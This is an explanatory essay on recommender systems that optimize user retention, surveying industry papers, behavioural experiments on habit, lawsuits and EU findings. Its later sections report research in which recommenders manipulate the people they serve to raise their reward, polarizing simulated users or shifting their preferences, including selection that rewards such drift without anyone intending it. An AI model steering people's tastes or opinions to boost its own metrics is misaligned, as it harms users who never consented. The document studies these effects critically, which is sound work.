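A user may come back after a session with one good video and one irrelevant one, and a reward based only on the time until the next visit would credit both. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) try to divide the credit more finely in *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks*. Their method treats possible sessions as routes through a branching network and assigns an amount of "flow" to each state the user can be in. Training adjusts the flow so that the amount at the end of a session matches that session's retention reward.

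In the live version, the retention reward is 1 divided by the gap, so a session followed by an 8-hour gap gets three times the reward of one followed by a 24-hour gap. If these were the only two possible sessions, training would push the policy to produce the first 75% of the time and the second 25%, whereas a policy that minimized the expected gap would always choose the first. Producing sessions in proportion to their reward makes recommendations more varied and lets the system keep learning about alternatives.

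To pass the reward back from the end of the session, training makes the two sides of this equation match at every step:

**flow(now) × forward probability = e^(αr) × flow(next) × backward probability**

The forward probability is the chance that the policy moves the user from the current state to the next. The backward probability is the estimated chance that a user in the next state came from the current one. The step's immediate reward, r, includes signals such as clicks and watch time, and α sets its importance. A recommendation becomes more likely if it earns an immediate reward or leads to states from which users tend to return soon.

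The immediate reward mattered even for retention. When Liu and colleagues removed it in a simulation, the click rate fell by 45% and simulated users took 4.7% longer to come back. With the full reward, they came back after 1.50 days on average, compared with 1.79 under Kuaishou's earlier method.

The gains were much smaller in live tests. Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at Kuaishou, tested the method in two ranking stages of a commercial video platform. Next-day retention rose by 0.015% in the earlier stage, where the method replaced fixed weights, but did not detectably change overall in the later stage, which already used reinforcement learning. Among less active users, retention rose by 0.069% in the earlier stage and 0.056% in the later one. Watch time rose by 0.56% and 0.22%, respectively. These increases were many times the overall gains in retention, so the method may have improved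 the immediate part of its reward more than return visits.

### Newer systems

Pinterest chose a signal closer to Spotify's. Its users save posts, called Pins, to their profiles. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that credits a recommendation if someone saves the Pin and later returns to it. Opening the saved Pin within a week counts as a return, as does scrolling past it on the same day. The ranking model predicts the chance of a return, and the ranking formula gives that prediction 1.27 times the weight of a save.

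In a two-month A/B test with about 24 million users, the number of active users rose by 0.1% and total time on Pinterest by 0.39%. Jiang and colleagues chose the signal partly because people who revisit a Pin sooner are active on more days over the following month. They caution that very active people may simply revisit sooner, a problem the A/B test avoids.

The change also raised saves most for topics with high predicted revisits, such as beauty and architecture, and tended to lower them for finance, health and quotations. People save many Pins about health, parenting and crafts but seldom reopen them. Someone who saves a craft idea and then makes it from memory has used the recommendation, but Pinterest records no revisit.

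Kuaishou has also tried rewarding its recommender for the relationship between a viewer and a creator, rather than for single videos or whole sessions. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a test on 20% of the users of Kuaishou's short-video feed, in which weekly retention rose by 0.021% and average watch time by 0.131%. Kuaishou's researchers had earlier used the method on a live-streaming feed to increase revenue, and revenue rose by 39%. The method can therefore serve very different goals, depending on which part of the relationship the platform rewards.

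*SWIM* (2026) describes a Kuaishou model that learns from whole sessions to choose the best of about 70 possible lists of videos. In a seven-day test, a seven-day retention measure rose by 0.048% (95% confidence interval 0.01% to 0.09%) and time in the app by 0.351%. Because the test and the retention measure cover the same length of time, the test could not show whether the retention gain would continue.

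According to *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), Kuaishou judged its large generative recommender by seven-day retention and time in the app but trained the tested version on users' feedback to videos. Likes, comments and other interactions rose, but views of newly posted videos fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in a lighter version of the app. This loss affects creators first, and viewers' seven-day retention would hardly reflect it.

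### TikTok's stated goals

TikTok's goals are known mainly from a leaked document called "TikTok Algo 101", which Ben Smith described in the New York Times in December 2021. The document listed retention and time spent as the two measures TikTok optimized to gain daily active users. The simplified ranking formula it gave added up predicted likes, comments, plays and playing time, each multiplied by a weight. The document therefore shows that retention was a company goal, but not that TikTok trained its models on return visits as Kuaishou did.

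Outside research adds little on this point. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) examined viewing histories that users donated and suggests that TikTok may limit videos from accounts people follow in order to maximize attention and retention. Viewing histories can show what TikTok recommended, but they are weak evidence of the company's reasons.

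### What each design can mistake for success

Spotify's method has much less noise because it ignores everything except one show, but for the same reason it cannot detect most side effects. Maystre and colleagues assume that recommending a show has no effect on other listening, though they acknowledge that a new podcast may replace an old one and that a bad suggestion may make someone close the app. Their model also gives every user a fixed chance of leaving Spotify, whatever the system recommends. The method rewards return visits to a show, whether or not those visits keep users on Spotify.

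Recommending a daily news podcast to a listener who then drops another one for it can therefore look like a great success, even if total listening stays the same. Counting days also favors shows that publish often. A daily podcast offers something new on each of the 59 days after the first listen, and a weekly one on only eight or nine. A six-part series that someone finishes in a weekend gets at most two days of credit, even if they remember it for years.

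Kuaishou's gap between visits includes the side effects that Spotify leaves out, because an annoying video can delay the next visit whatever else the person watched. But the gap also depends on sleep, work, notifications and the news. It can be ten minutes for someone who closes the app in frustration and then tries again, and eight hours for someone who enjoys an evening of videos and then goes to sleep. The added rewards for watch time and interactions help separate good videos from bad ones within a session, but they also bring back the weaknesses of those signals.

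A/B tests can show that a new system changed how often people come back, but not which videos made the difference or whether coming back was a good outcome. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026), an experiment on the job-matching platform Wantedly Visit, counts previously active users as lost if they do not log in during the test, though some of them may have found a job.

Neither Spotify nor Kuaishou observes why a user came back. Spotify's model gives the same credit to a listener who waited all week for an episode as to one who lets it play from habit, and Kuaishou measures the same gap between visits whether the person reopened the app to see a favorite creator or out of boredom.

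## Whether return visits show benefit or habit

Platforms that train on return visits usually assume that people return to what does them good. They have to make some assumption, because their logs record that people came back but not why. This assumption is more plausible than assuming that people click on or spend time on what does them good, but several experiments show where it fails.

### The case for return visits

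Returning to an app takes a new decision, whereas staying takes no effort because the next video starts by itself. By the time people return, they have had hours to notice how the last visit left them, and they could open any other app or none. A misleading thumbnail can get someone to click and a cliffhanger can keep them watching for ten more minutes, but neither does much to bring back someone who remembers being disappointed. Someone who has opened an app 200 times also knows what to expect from it, unlike someone judging a single video by its title.

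*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at Meta, starts from the intuition that viewing of no real use to people may bring them back soon afterward but won't keep bringing them back for long.

Some randomized evidence is consistent with the view that return visits reflect benefit. When Bing deliberately worsened its search results, people gradually came back less often. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied "tolerance", which means carrying on with a recommended item after realizing you don't want it. In two surveys, of 6,644 and 3,864 people, respondents said tolerance repeatedly wasted their time and frustrated them. In logs from shopping and short-video platforms, people who did it more were less active, though this is only a correlation. The researchers then relabeled such viewings in the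 training data of a video platform with millions of users, so that the recommender no longer treated them as ordinary interest. In A/B tests, this raised next-day retention by up to 0.67%.

That is a large gain for a retention measure, though it is the best result from several deployments. It suggests that people stay away from an app that wastes their time. But an impulse from the last session could still bring people back the next day, and Zou and colleagues caution that people may return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives.

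### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host refills it, although the guest may have hoped someone would take the bowl away. The paper models the user as two selves who want different things.

The user sees a stream of items. With probability p, an item tempts the impulsive self, and the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. Each item also takes time that would have been worth W to the user if spent on something else.

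A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts 1 / (1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W to the user. In the second, the reflective self has finished but the impulsive self keeps scrolling, for p / (1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the phases gives

**net value = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)**

**session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)**

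In an invented case with W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, suppose the platform makes its items steadily more tempting without making them any better:

| Chance that an item tempts the impulsive self (p) | Items per session | Net value of a visit | Does the user visit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 19, if the user came | −4 | No |

As p rises from 0 to 0.8, sessions get 40% longer while the user loses four-fifths of the benefit. Once p passes five-sixths, a visit is no longer worth the user's time and the user quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that when a platform can change only how tempting its items are, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit.

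The platform can't tell from session length whether users are worse off, because better content also lengthens sessions. If the platform had instead held the reflective self's interest for longer, raising q to about 0.93 with p at 0, sessions would also last 14 items, but each visit would be worth 7 instead of 1. In the model, if tempting items are also somewhat more valuable, a small increase in temptation can help the user, though further increases do harm.

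In this model the reflective self decides whether to visit, so return visits, unlike minutes spent, show that the user expects to gain something. They don't show how much, since the user in the table visits just as reliably for a gain of 1 as for a gain of 5. A platform that tracked only retention would not notice the gain shrinking until it was about to lose the user.

The argument also holds only if people forecast their own behavior correctly. A user who believes p is 0.5 when it is 0.9 expects to gain 4 from each visit but loses 4 instead. If the user never learns from the experience, they keep visiting.

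### Inferring value from the timing of visits

Agarwal and colleagues find it unrealistic that a user either visits or quits. In their model, good and bad experiences raise or lower how often someone comes back. Each session temporarily increases the rate of later visits, partly through impulse and partly through considered value:

**visit rate = base rate + sum over past sessions of (α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t))**

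Here t is the time since a session. α₁ is the number of extra visits that the session eventually triggers through impulse, and α₂ is the number it triggers through value. β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the two effects fade.

Suppose both α's are 0.2 and time is measured in days, with β₁ set to 4 and β₂ to 1, as in most of Agarwal and colleagues' simulations. Immediately after the session, impulse raises the visit rate by 0.8 a day and value raises it by 0.2. One day later, the increases are 0.015 and 0.074, so a visit that the session triggers at that point is about five times as likely to come from value as from impulse. In the long run, each effect adds 0.2 visits in total.

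The α's depend on the session's content. If users tend to return in a burst within hours of watching gossip videos, but slightly more often for a whole week after watching skiing lessons, the method attributes the first pattern to impulse and the second to value. It then ranks items only by their estimated value to each user.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the two effects can be told apart from the timing of visits alone. The proof needs several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful for a real platform:

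- The effect of impulse must fade faster than the effect of value. When the researchers gave both the same speed in a simulation, the estimates of what the user valued became very inaccurate.
- What a session contains must not depend on when the user visited before. Real recommenders update after every visit, which breaks this condition.
- One person's visits must not affect another's, although people often open a social app because a friend has just posted.
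- The user must not have a lasting addiction, in which visits no longer depend on how good the previous ones were. The model leaves this out.

The method depends mostly on the first and last assumptions. It identifies value by how long its effect lasts, so a habit that lasted for months would look the same as considered value.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on data generated by their own model, so the tests show that the estimation works when the model's assumptions are true. The tests also used far more data than any one person could supply. One experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each from a single simulated user, and a real person visiting ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave alike.

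The model still gives a reason to doubt some existing rewards. Kuaishou's reinforcement learning gives the highest reward to sessions after which people reopen the app soonest. If impulse does fade faster, the quickest return visits are the most likely to be impulsive. Agarwal and colleagues similarly warn that a platform could raise its number of daily active users by showing tempting content often enough to keep triggering the next visit.

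### How much use people would rather avoid

Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song measured habit and self-control directly in *Digital Addiction* (2022). They recruited about 2,000 American smartphone users in 2020 and installed an app that recorded screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers offered one randomly chosen group $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use of these apps over three weeks. The group cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes a day less. Today's use therefore depends partly on recent use, which is how the researchers define habit formation.

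Another group got a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps, with changes taking effect the next day. Nobody paid them to use it. Over 12 weeks, they spent 22 minutes a day (about 16%) less on the apps than people without the tool. Someone without self-control problems would have little reason to restrict tomorrow's use today. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to both results and estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

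The habit result matters most for return visits. If a platform used badges or a run of notifications to get people to visit more often for a few weeks, and those visits became a habit, retention would stay higher after the push ended, even if the extra visits did nobody any good. A long test would then show a lasting gain, but not whether it came from habit or benefit. However, Allcott and colleagues paid people to use the apps less, so their experiment didn't test whether pushing use up has an equally lasting effect.

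The 31% applies to minutes and doesn't distinguish between opening an app too often and staying too long. If most of the excess comes from staying too long, return visits are a better measure of benefit than the 31% implies. Self-control problems also don't explain the other 69% of use, which is hard to reconcile with the view that people come back mainly because they can't help it. But the experiment also found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems. This is the forecasting mistake that would keep the user in the table coming back even though the visits leave them worse off.

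### Coming back because others are there

A person can decide to visit after careful thought and still wish the platform did not exist. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth tested this with American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), using choices that could have real financial consequences.

They first asked how much money students would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. Economists would usually treat these amounts as the value students got from the apps. The researchers then asked students about a deactivation that would include the other students at their university. On average, users would pay $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram to have this happen.

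The two sets of answers are consistent if students dislike being the only one absent. A student who leaves alone misses jokes, invitations and news that everyone else has seen. Much of the $59 then compensates students for being left out, which happens because the platform is popular.

Fear of missing out makes return visits harder to interpret than habit does. A student who opens Instagram to avoid missing something has thought about the choice, so even a method that perfectly separated impulse from reflection would count the visit as a benefit. An ordinary A/B test would also miss the problem, because it changes the app for scattered individuals while their friends keep using it as before.

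The result comes from students valuing two apps over four weeks, and the averages don't show that some of them would have been sorry if the apps had disappeared. It is also weak evidence about services that people use alone. A Netflix member may feel some pressure to watch what colleagues are discussing, but far less than a student whose friends make their plans on Instagram.

### What quality signals do to retention

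Platforms' own experiments offer another kind of evidence. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from their workshop and published results that adding quality signals to a ranking can raise retention, even where it lowers engagement at first. YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos and Facebook's protections against clickbait both lowered use at first and raised it later.

If people came back only out of compulsion, removing the most compulsive material should have driven some of them away permanently. In these cases use eventually rose, so people seem to respond to quality, though slowly. This is probably the best reason to aim for return visits rather than minutes spent. It also gives a company that cares only about growth some reason to show people better material.

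This evidence is limited, though. Companies chose which of these results to publish, and such reversals are probably rare. The YouTube and Facebook results also measure viewing time and activity rather than return visits.

Cunningham and colleagues also find strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement raises retention. Adding quality to the ranking raises it further, so a company can't tell from a rise in retention whether it has given people more quality or just more of what they click on. Higher retention also doesn't establish that people are better off. Daily use of Facebook rose after the switch to meaningful social interactions, with no detectable difference in general well-being.

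### What courts and regulators have found

Plaintiffs in the United States allege that companies deliberately designed their platforms to be used compulsively. In March 2026, in the first of these cases to go to trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). AP (2026), reporting on Meta's appeal, describes the jury as having decided that Meta built its platforms to get young people hooked and disregarded the effect on them.

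In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July, and YouTube appealed a few days later (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The verdict is a finding about harm to one person, and a higher court may still reverse it.

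Most of the other prominent cases have ended without a finding. The next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with all the companies. In August Meta agreed to settle with nearly every state and territory for up to $18 billion, and promised to change Facebook and Instagram for teenagers. A federal judge approved a $17.1 billion deal with 29 states, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

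At the end of October, a second Los Angeles trial was expected to proceed against Snap alone, after Meta, TikTok and YouTube had settled with the two teenage plaintiffs. The plaintiffs allege that features such as autoplay and infinite scroll gave them compulsive habits. The companies deny this. Also in October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found that the company had misled users about privacy and hate speech, so that order does not bear on addictive design.

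Internal documents, such as the leaked "TikTok Algo 101", leave little doubt that companies set goals for time and return visits. In a 2023 complaint against Meta, a group of states quoted a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg set a goal of raising time spent by 12% over three years. In October 2024, NPR reported on passages that Kentucky's attorney general had meant to redact from a complaint against TikTok. According to the complaint, TikTok had found that people form a habit after watching 260 videos. Kentucky's lawyers added that someone who had watched that many was likely to become addicted.

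These documents are good evidence of what companies wanted and measured, but weaker evidence of what happened to users. Lawyers also selected the passages to support their case. A company that sets a goal for return visits may be trying to meet it by making a better product. In the Kentucky complaint, it was the state that went from "habit" to "addicted."

In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission criticized infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalized recommender. It also faulted TikTok for disregarding indicators of compulsive use, including "the frequency with which users open the app".

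Kuaishou's researchers reported more frequent opening of their app as a success, and Instagram's engineers judge changes to the ranking formula by the number of sessions. The Commission treats frequent opening as a possible sign of compulsive use. The number of visits alone can't establish either interpretation. The Commission also lists the time that minors spend on TikTok at night, which is more informative because few people would argue that a child who opens the app at three in the morning has made a considered choice.

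Further findings on the protection of minors followed in July, and in November the Commission turned to the recommender itself. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it objects that the more someone interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends. Officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what users explicitly say they want (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

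All of these findings are preliminary, meaning they are formal accusations that TikTok can still answer. The company dismissed the February findings as "entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*) and later called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate". A final decision against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue.

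### Tests that would separate benefit from habit

A platform could run its own version of the limits experiment. It would randomly assign users to receive a ranking change or not, as usual, and offer some users in each group a way to cap how often they open the app, starting the next day. If the change brings people back because it helps them, few should want to prevent the extra visits. If demand for caps rises along with visits, the change is probably working through impulse. The cap should apply to the number of visits, because a limit on minutes, which most existing tools use, wouldn't show whether people want the extra visits.

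The tool also has to work, because people who ignore a weak reminder haven't shown that they are content with their use. The Commission considers TikTok's time-management tools easy to dismiss. According to the documents NPR described, a default limit that TikTok gave teenagers reduced their average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok evaluates such tools in its risk assessment by how many people adopt them, which doesn't show what effect they have.

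Paying people to stop using a platform tests habit more directly. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Gentzkow paid some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American elections. These users reported slightly higher well-being than the control group and used Facebook less after the break. They also asked for less money to take another one. If their earlier visits had reflected an accurate judgment of Facebook's value, a month away should not have changed that judgment much.

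We can't tell from the experiment whether the break weakened a habit or showed people they could manage without Facebook. In either case, their earlier return visits made the service look more valuable to them than it was. To detect a collective trap as well, researchers would have to pay whole groups of friends to leave together and compare them with people who left alone.

Platforms already prompt people to take breaks, but usually with a different aim. *Learning to Take a Break*, by Saig and Rosenfeld, proposes learning the best timing of breaks for each user to sustain long-term engagement. A break succeeds by that standard when the person comes back, but coming back may reflect either benefit or habit.

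Delayed surveys are the cheapest option. A day or a week after a visit, the platform would email people to ask whether they were glad they had visited. Using email would also reach those who haven't returned. The platform would still have to correct for differences between people who answer and people who don't.

Suppose a group of users makes 5,000 visits a week under the existing ranking and is later glad of 70% of them, or 3,500. Under a new ranking, a group of the same size makes 5,050 visits and is glad of 69%, or about 3,485. Visits have risen by 1%, which most platforms would consider a success, but users are glad of fewer visits than before. To have a good chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference in the share of visits users are glad of, the platform would need about 33,000 answers from each group. If 2% of people respond, as in Google's surveys, it would have to send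 about 1.65 million surveys to each group.

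## Whether long-horizon recommenders change what people want

Surveys, caps and delayed questions can help show whether people are getting what they want, but a recommender could also pass these tests by changing what people want. This concern applies most to systems trained on later rewards. Today's recommendations can alter a user's tastes, opinions and habits, which affect what the user does tomorrow. Training on tomorrow's rewards therefore favors recommendations that leave the user easier to satisfy or more likely to stay. Training only on the next click doesn't reward such changes, though it can still cause them by accident.

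### A two-step example

Suppose a user has a 50% chance of clicking on a cooking video and a 40% chance of clicking on a celebrity gossip video. Cooking videos leave these chances as they are, but one gossip video raises the chance of a click on the next one to 70%. All the numbers are invented. The system makes two recommendations:

| Recommendations | Expected clicks, first video | Expected clicks, second video | Total |
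|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, then cooking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Cooking, then gossip | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Gossip, then cooking | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Gossip, then gossip | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

A system that maximizes the next click shows cooking both times. A system that weights both clicks equally and maximizes their total shows gossip both times, giving up 0.1 clicks now to gain 0.2 later. With a discount factor γ on the second click, gossip yields more discounted clicks if 0.4 + 0.7γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ, which means γ must be above 0.5.

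If the user had started with a 50% chance of clicking on gossip and a 40% chance of clicking on cooking, the next-click system would also have shown gossip first and strengthened the taste for it. But it would have done so only because gossip was already more likely to get a click, whereas the long-horizon system will lose clicks to change the user's taste.

The change need not be bad. The first video could be a piano lesson that gives someone a lasting love of the instrument. But the system has an incentive to cause any change that raises its reward, whether or not the user would welcome it.

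The incentive to change users also matters only if the system can learn that its recommendations have that effect. YouTube's 2019 recommender counted rewards over only about an evening, so it would have received almost no reward for a taste that took months to form. Mladenov and colleagues found that even with a much longer horizon, slow changes in users were very hard to learn from noisy behavior. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect some pressure toward changing users, but it doesn't show how strong that pressure is.

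### How selection can lengthen the horizon

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed one way that a simple safeguard, training only on the next click, can fail. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, such as in who uses a news service or what those users like. They call an incentive to cause such a change hidden if the algorithm behaves as though the incentive did not exist.

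They first tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its past self. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it one point in the next round. An agent trained only on the current round should never cooperate, and agents trained by the ordinary method almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often cooperated, although each still learned only from its current reward. Agents that happened to cooperate tended to score better, so the selection step copied them.

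The same thing happened in a simulated news service. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. The recommender learns to predict the click. Krueger and colleagues assumed that seeing an article always increases interest in its topic and that people come back more often if they like what they see. They compared 20 runs that used population-based training with 20 that did not. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.

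The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so their result shows that selection can increase drift but doesn't show that real users drift this way. It still matters because many platforms select among versions of a recommender. Instagram, for example, judges changes to its ranking formula largely by the number of sessions. A version that brought people back by changing their tastes could pass that test even if no one had trained it to change them. The selection pressure is probably weaker than in the simulation, since a company compares far fewer versions and people review the launches.

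Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that no learner stayed long enough to benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### A recommender that polarizes simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied systems that train on later rewards. They modeled a causal chain in which a recommendation affects the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, which determine the reward. They say a system exploits "user tampering" if it ever recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This definition is precise, but it is much easier to apply in a simulation because nobody can remove that effect for real users.

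In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a system recommends 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing posts from the opposing side makes people more partisan, which raises their chance of clicking on posts from their own side to at most 75%.

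They trained the system by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their politics. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. By the second half, these users were more left-wing, and the system showed them left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave centrists what they already liked, because it had no way of polarizing them. The system also used this strategy with four kinds of users that were not in its training.

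A much simpler policy earned similar rewards. It recommended at random for the first third of the session, then kept to whichever source had the best click rate. Tampering therefore added little reward, but repeated training runs still produced it. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this worrying, though it also suggests that a platform might be able to rule out tampering without losing much reward.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that opposing views polarize people. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that field experiments showing people more content from the other party have found both increases and decreases in polarization. The simulated users also stay for all 30 posts, however few they like, and never resist recommendations. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes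 ignore recommendations on purpose to protect their original opinions. Under the model's conditions, recommendations eventually stop directly affecting these people's opinions.

### Estimating and penalizing preference shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed that before launching a new recommender, platforms forecast how it would change users' preferences. A platform would train a model on logs of what users saw and chose, so that it can infer their current preferences and predict how these will develop. The platform can then simulate the same users under the new recommender and see how their preferences would change.

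To decide which changes are suspicious, the platform needs something to compare them with. Carroll and colleagues use two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences, and the other is the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, which they call natural shifts. They ask how much the items a user chose would have been worth to someone with each set of baseline preferences, and add these values to the training objective:

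**objective = value under current preferences + value under initial preferences + value under natural preferences**

They tested the method on simulated users whose tastes are represented as points on a circle. These users come to like what they expect to be shown, because that makes the service more enjoyable. Users with certain tastes choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving users toward those tastes. The table gives average totals over a simulated sequence of recommendations.

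| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next step only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long horizon raised engagement by 31%, but the items users chose had no value when judged by their initial tastes. The next-step recommender shifted users in the same direction, but less, which fits the idea that such systems can change users by accident. The penalty kept the long-horizon system much closer to both baselines.

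The penalty reduced engagement by 30%, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. Few companies that celebrate gains of a tenth of a percent would accept that. The loss was 14% when the researchers trained the recommenders on a model learned from the logs instead of directly on the simulated users. We can infer little about real platforms from either figure, because the researchers deliberately chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would gain by changing preferences. They say that real users' preferences probably change in more complicated ways.

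The choice of baseline is also disputable. A feed of random videos is a strange standard for what is natural, and using people's initial preferences as the baseline would penalize a recommender for helping them discover jazz. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalize some harmless changes, and they combine the baselines partly so that the system does not simply try to keep people as they are. Kasirzadeh and Evans see a similar problem with rewarding a system for the engagement predicted by a fixed model of the user's tastes. Someone who became interested in politics on their own would keep getting recommendations based on the old model.

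*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes a budget for preference change. It compares a user's expected preferences under the new system with those under a baseline system, and limits both how far they may diverge in one step and how much difference may accumulate over time. This allows some change, but somebody still has to choose the baseline and the size of the budget. Where preferences cannot be observed, the proposal would compare the choices people make in a fixed situation. That is also a useful standard for studies of real users, because people's choices can change when their options do, even if their preferences stay the same.

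### The 2019 report on YouTube

The argument reached a wide audience in June 2019, when the New York Times published Kevin Roose's "The Making of a YouTube Radical", about a young man who had been drawn into far-right videos. Roose discussed the reinforcement learning system that Chen and colleagues had described that year. He portrayed it as a long-term addiction machine, designed to broaden people's tastes so that they would watch many more videos. He also reported that Minmin Chen, the system's lead researcher, had told a conference that it could lead users toward a different state instead of recommending familiar content.

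YouTube confirmed that it used the system but said the purpose was to make recommendations more accurate by reducing a bias toward popular videos. The published tests give this reply some support, since one correction made the system nominate less commonly recommended videos far more often. Chen's remark is also ambiguous. The system's summary of a user, called the user state, changes with every video watched, so moving someone to a different state may mean that the system changed their tastes, or only that they watched another video. Neither the article nor YouTube's reply included a measurement of what users wanted before and after the system was introduced.

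### Audits of extreme recommendations

Research on real platforms can find at least three kinds of change. A recommender changes exposure when it shows people different things. It changes a habit when people keep doing something, such as opening an app or checking an account, after the recommendations that started it have stopped. It changes a preference when people want something different even with the same options as before and time to think. Most studies of radicalization on YouTube measure exposure.

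The usual method is an audit, in which automated accounts or paid volunteers follow recommendations according to a rule. The results have been mixed. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews one audit in which videos became slightly more extreme as the accounts followed more of YouTube's "up next" suggestions. In another, volunteers logged in to their own accounts and clicked on suggestions in a set position. The suggestions matched their politics only modestly and leaned center-right for everyone.

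An audit cannot show how much of this the recommender causes, because it does not show what people would have watched without it. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to estimate this from the viewing histories of 125 real users, some centrist and some who watched far-right channels. For each user, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that user's history, so that YouTube would treat them alike. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the user had chosen. The other three followed recommendations. One took the top suggestion, one took a random video from the sidebar, and one took a random video from the homepage.

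On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real users did. The gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos, though that group included only 17 histories. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage.

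Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences. Their experiment is good evidence that, in 2021 and 2022, YouTube's recommendations were not leading these users to more extreme videos than they were already choosing. It cannot show where those preferences came from. A user who had watched YouTube for ten years might have developed a taste for far-right videos because of its recommendations, and the method would count that taste as the user's own. The results also do not cover the period before YouTube changed its recommender in 2019.

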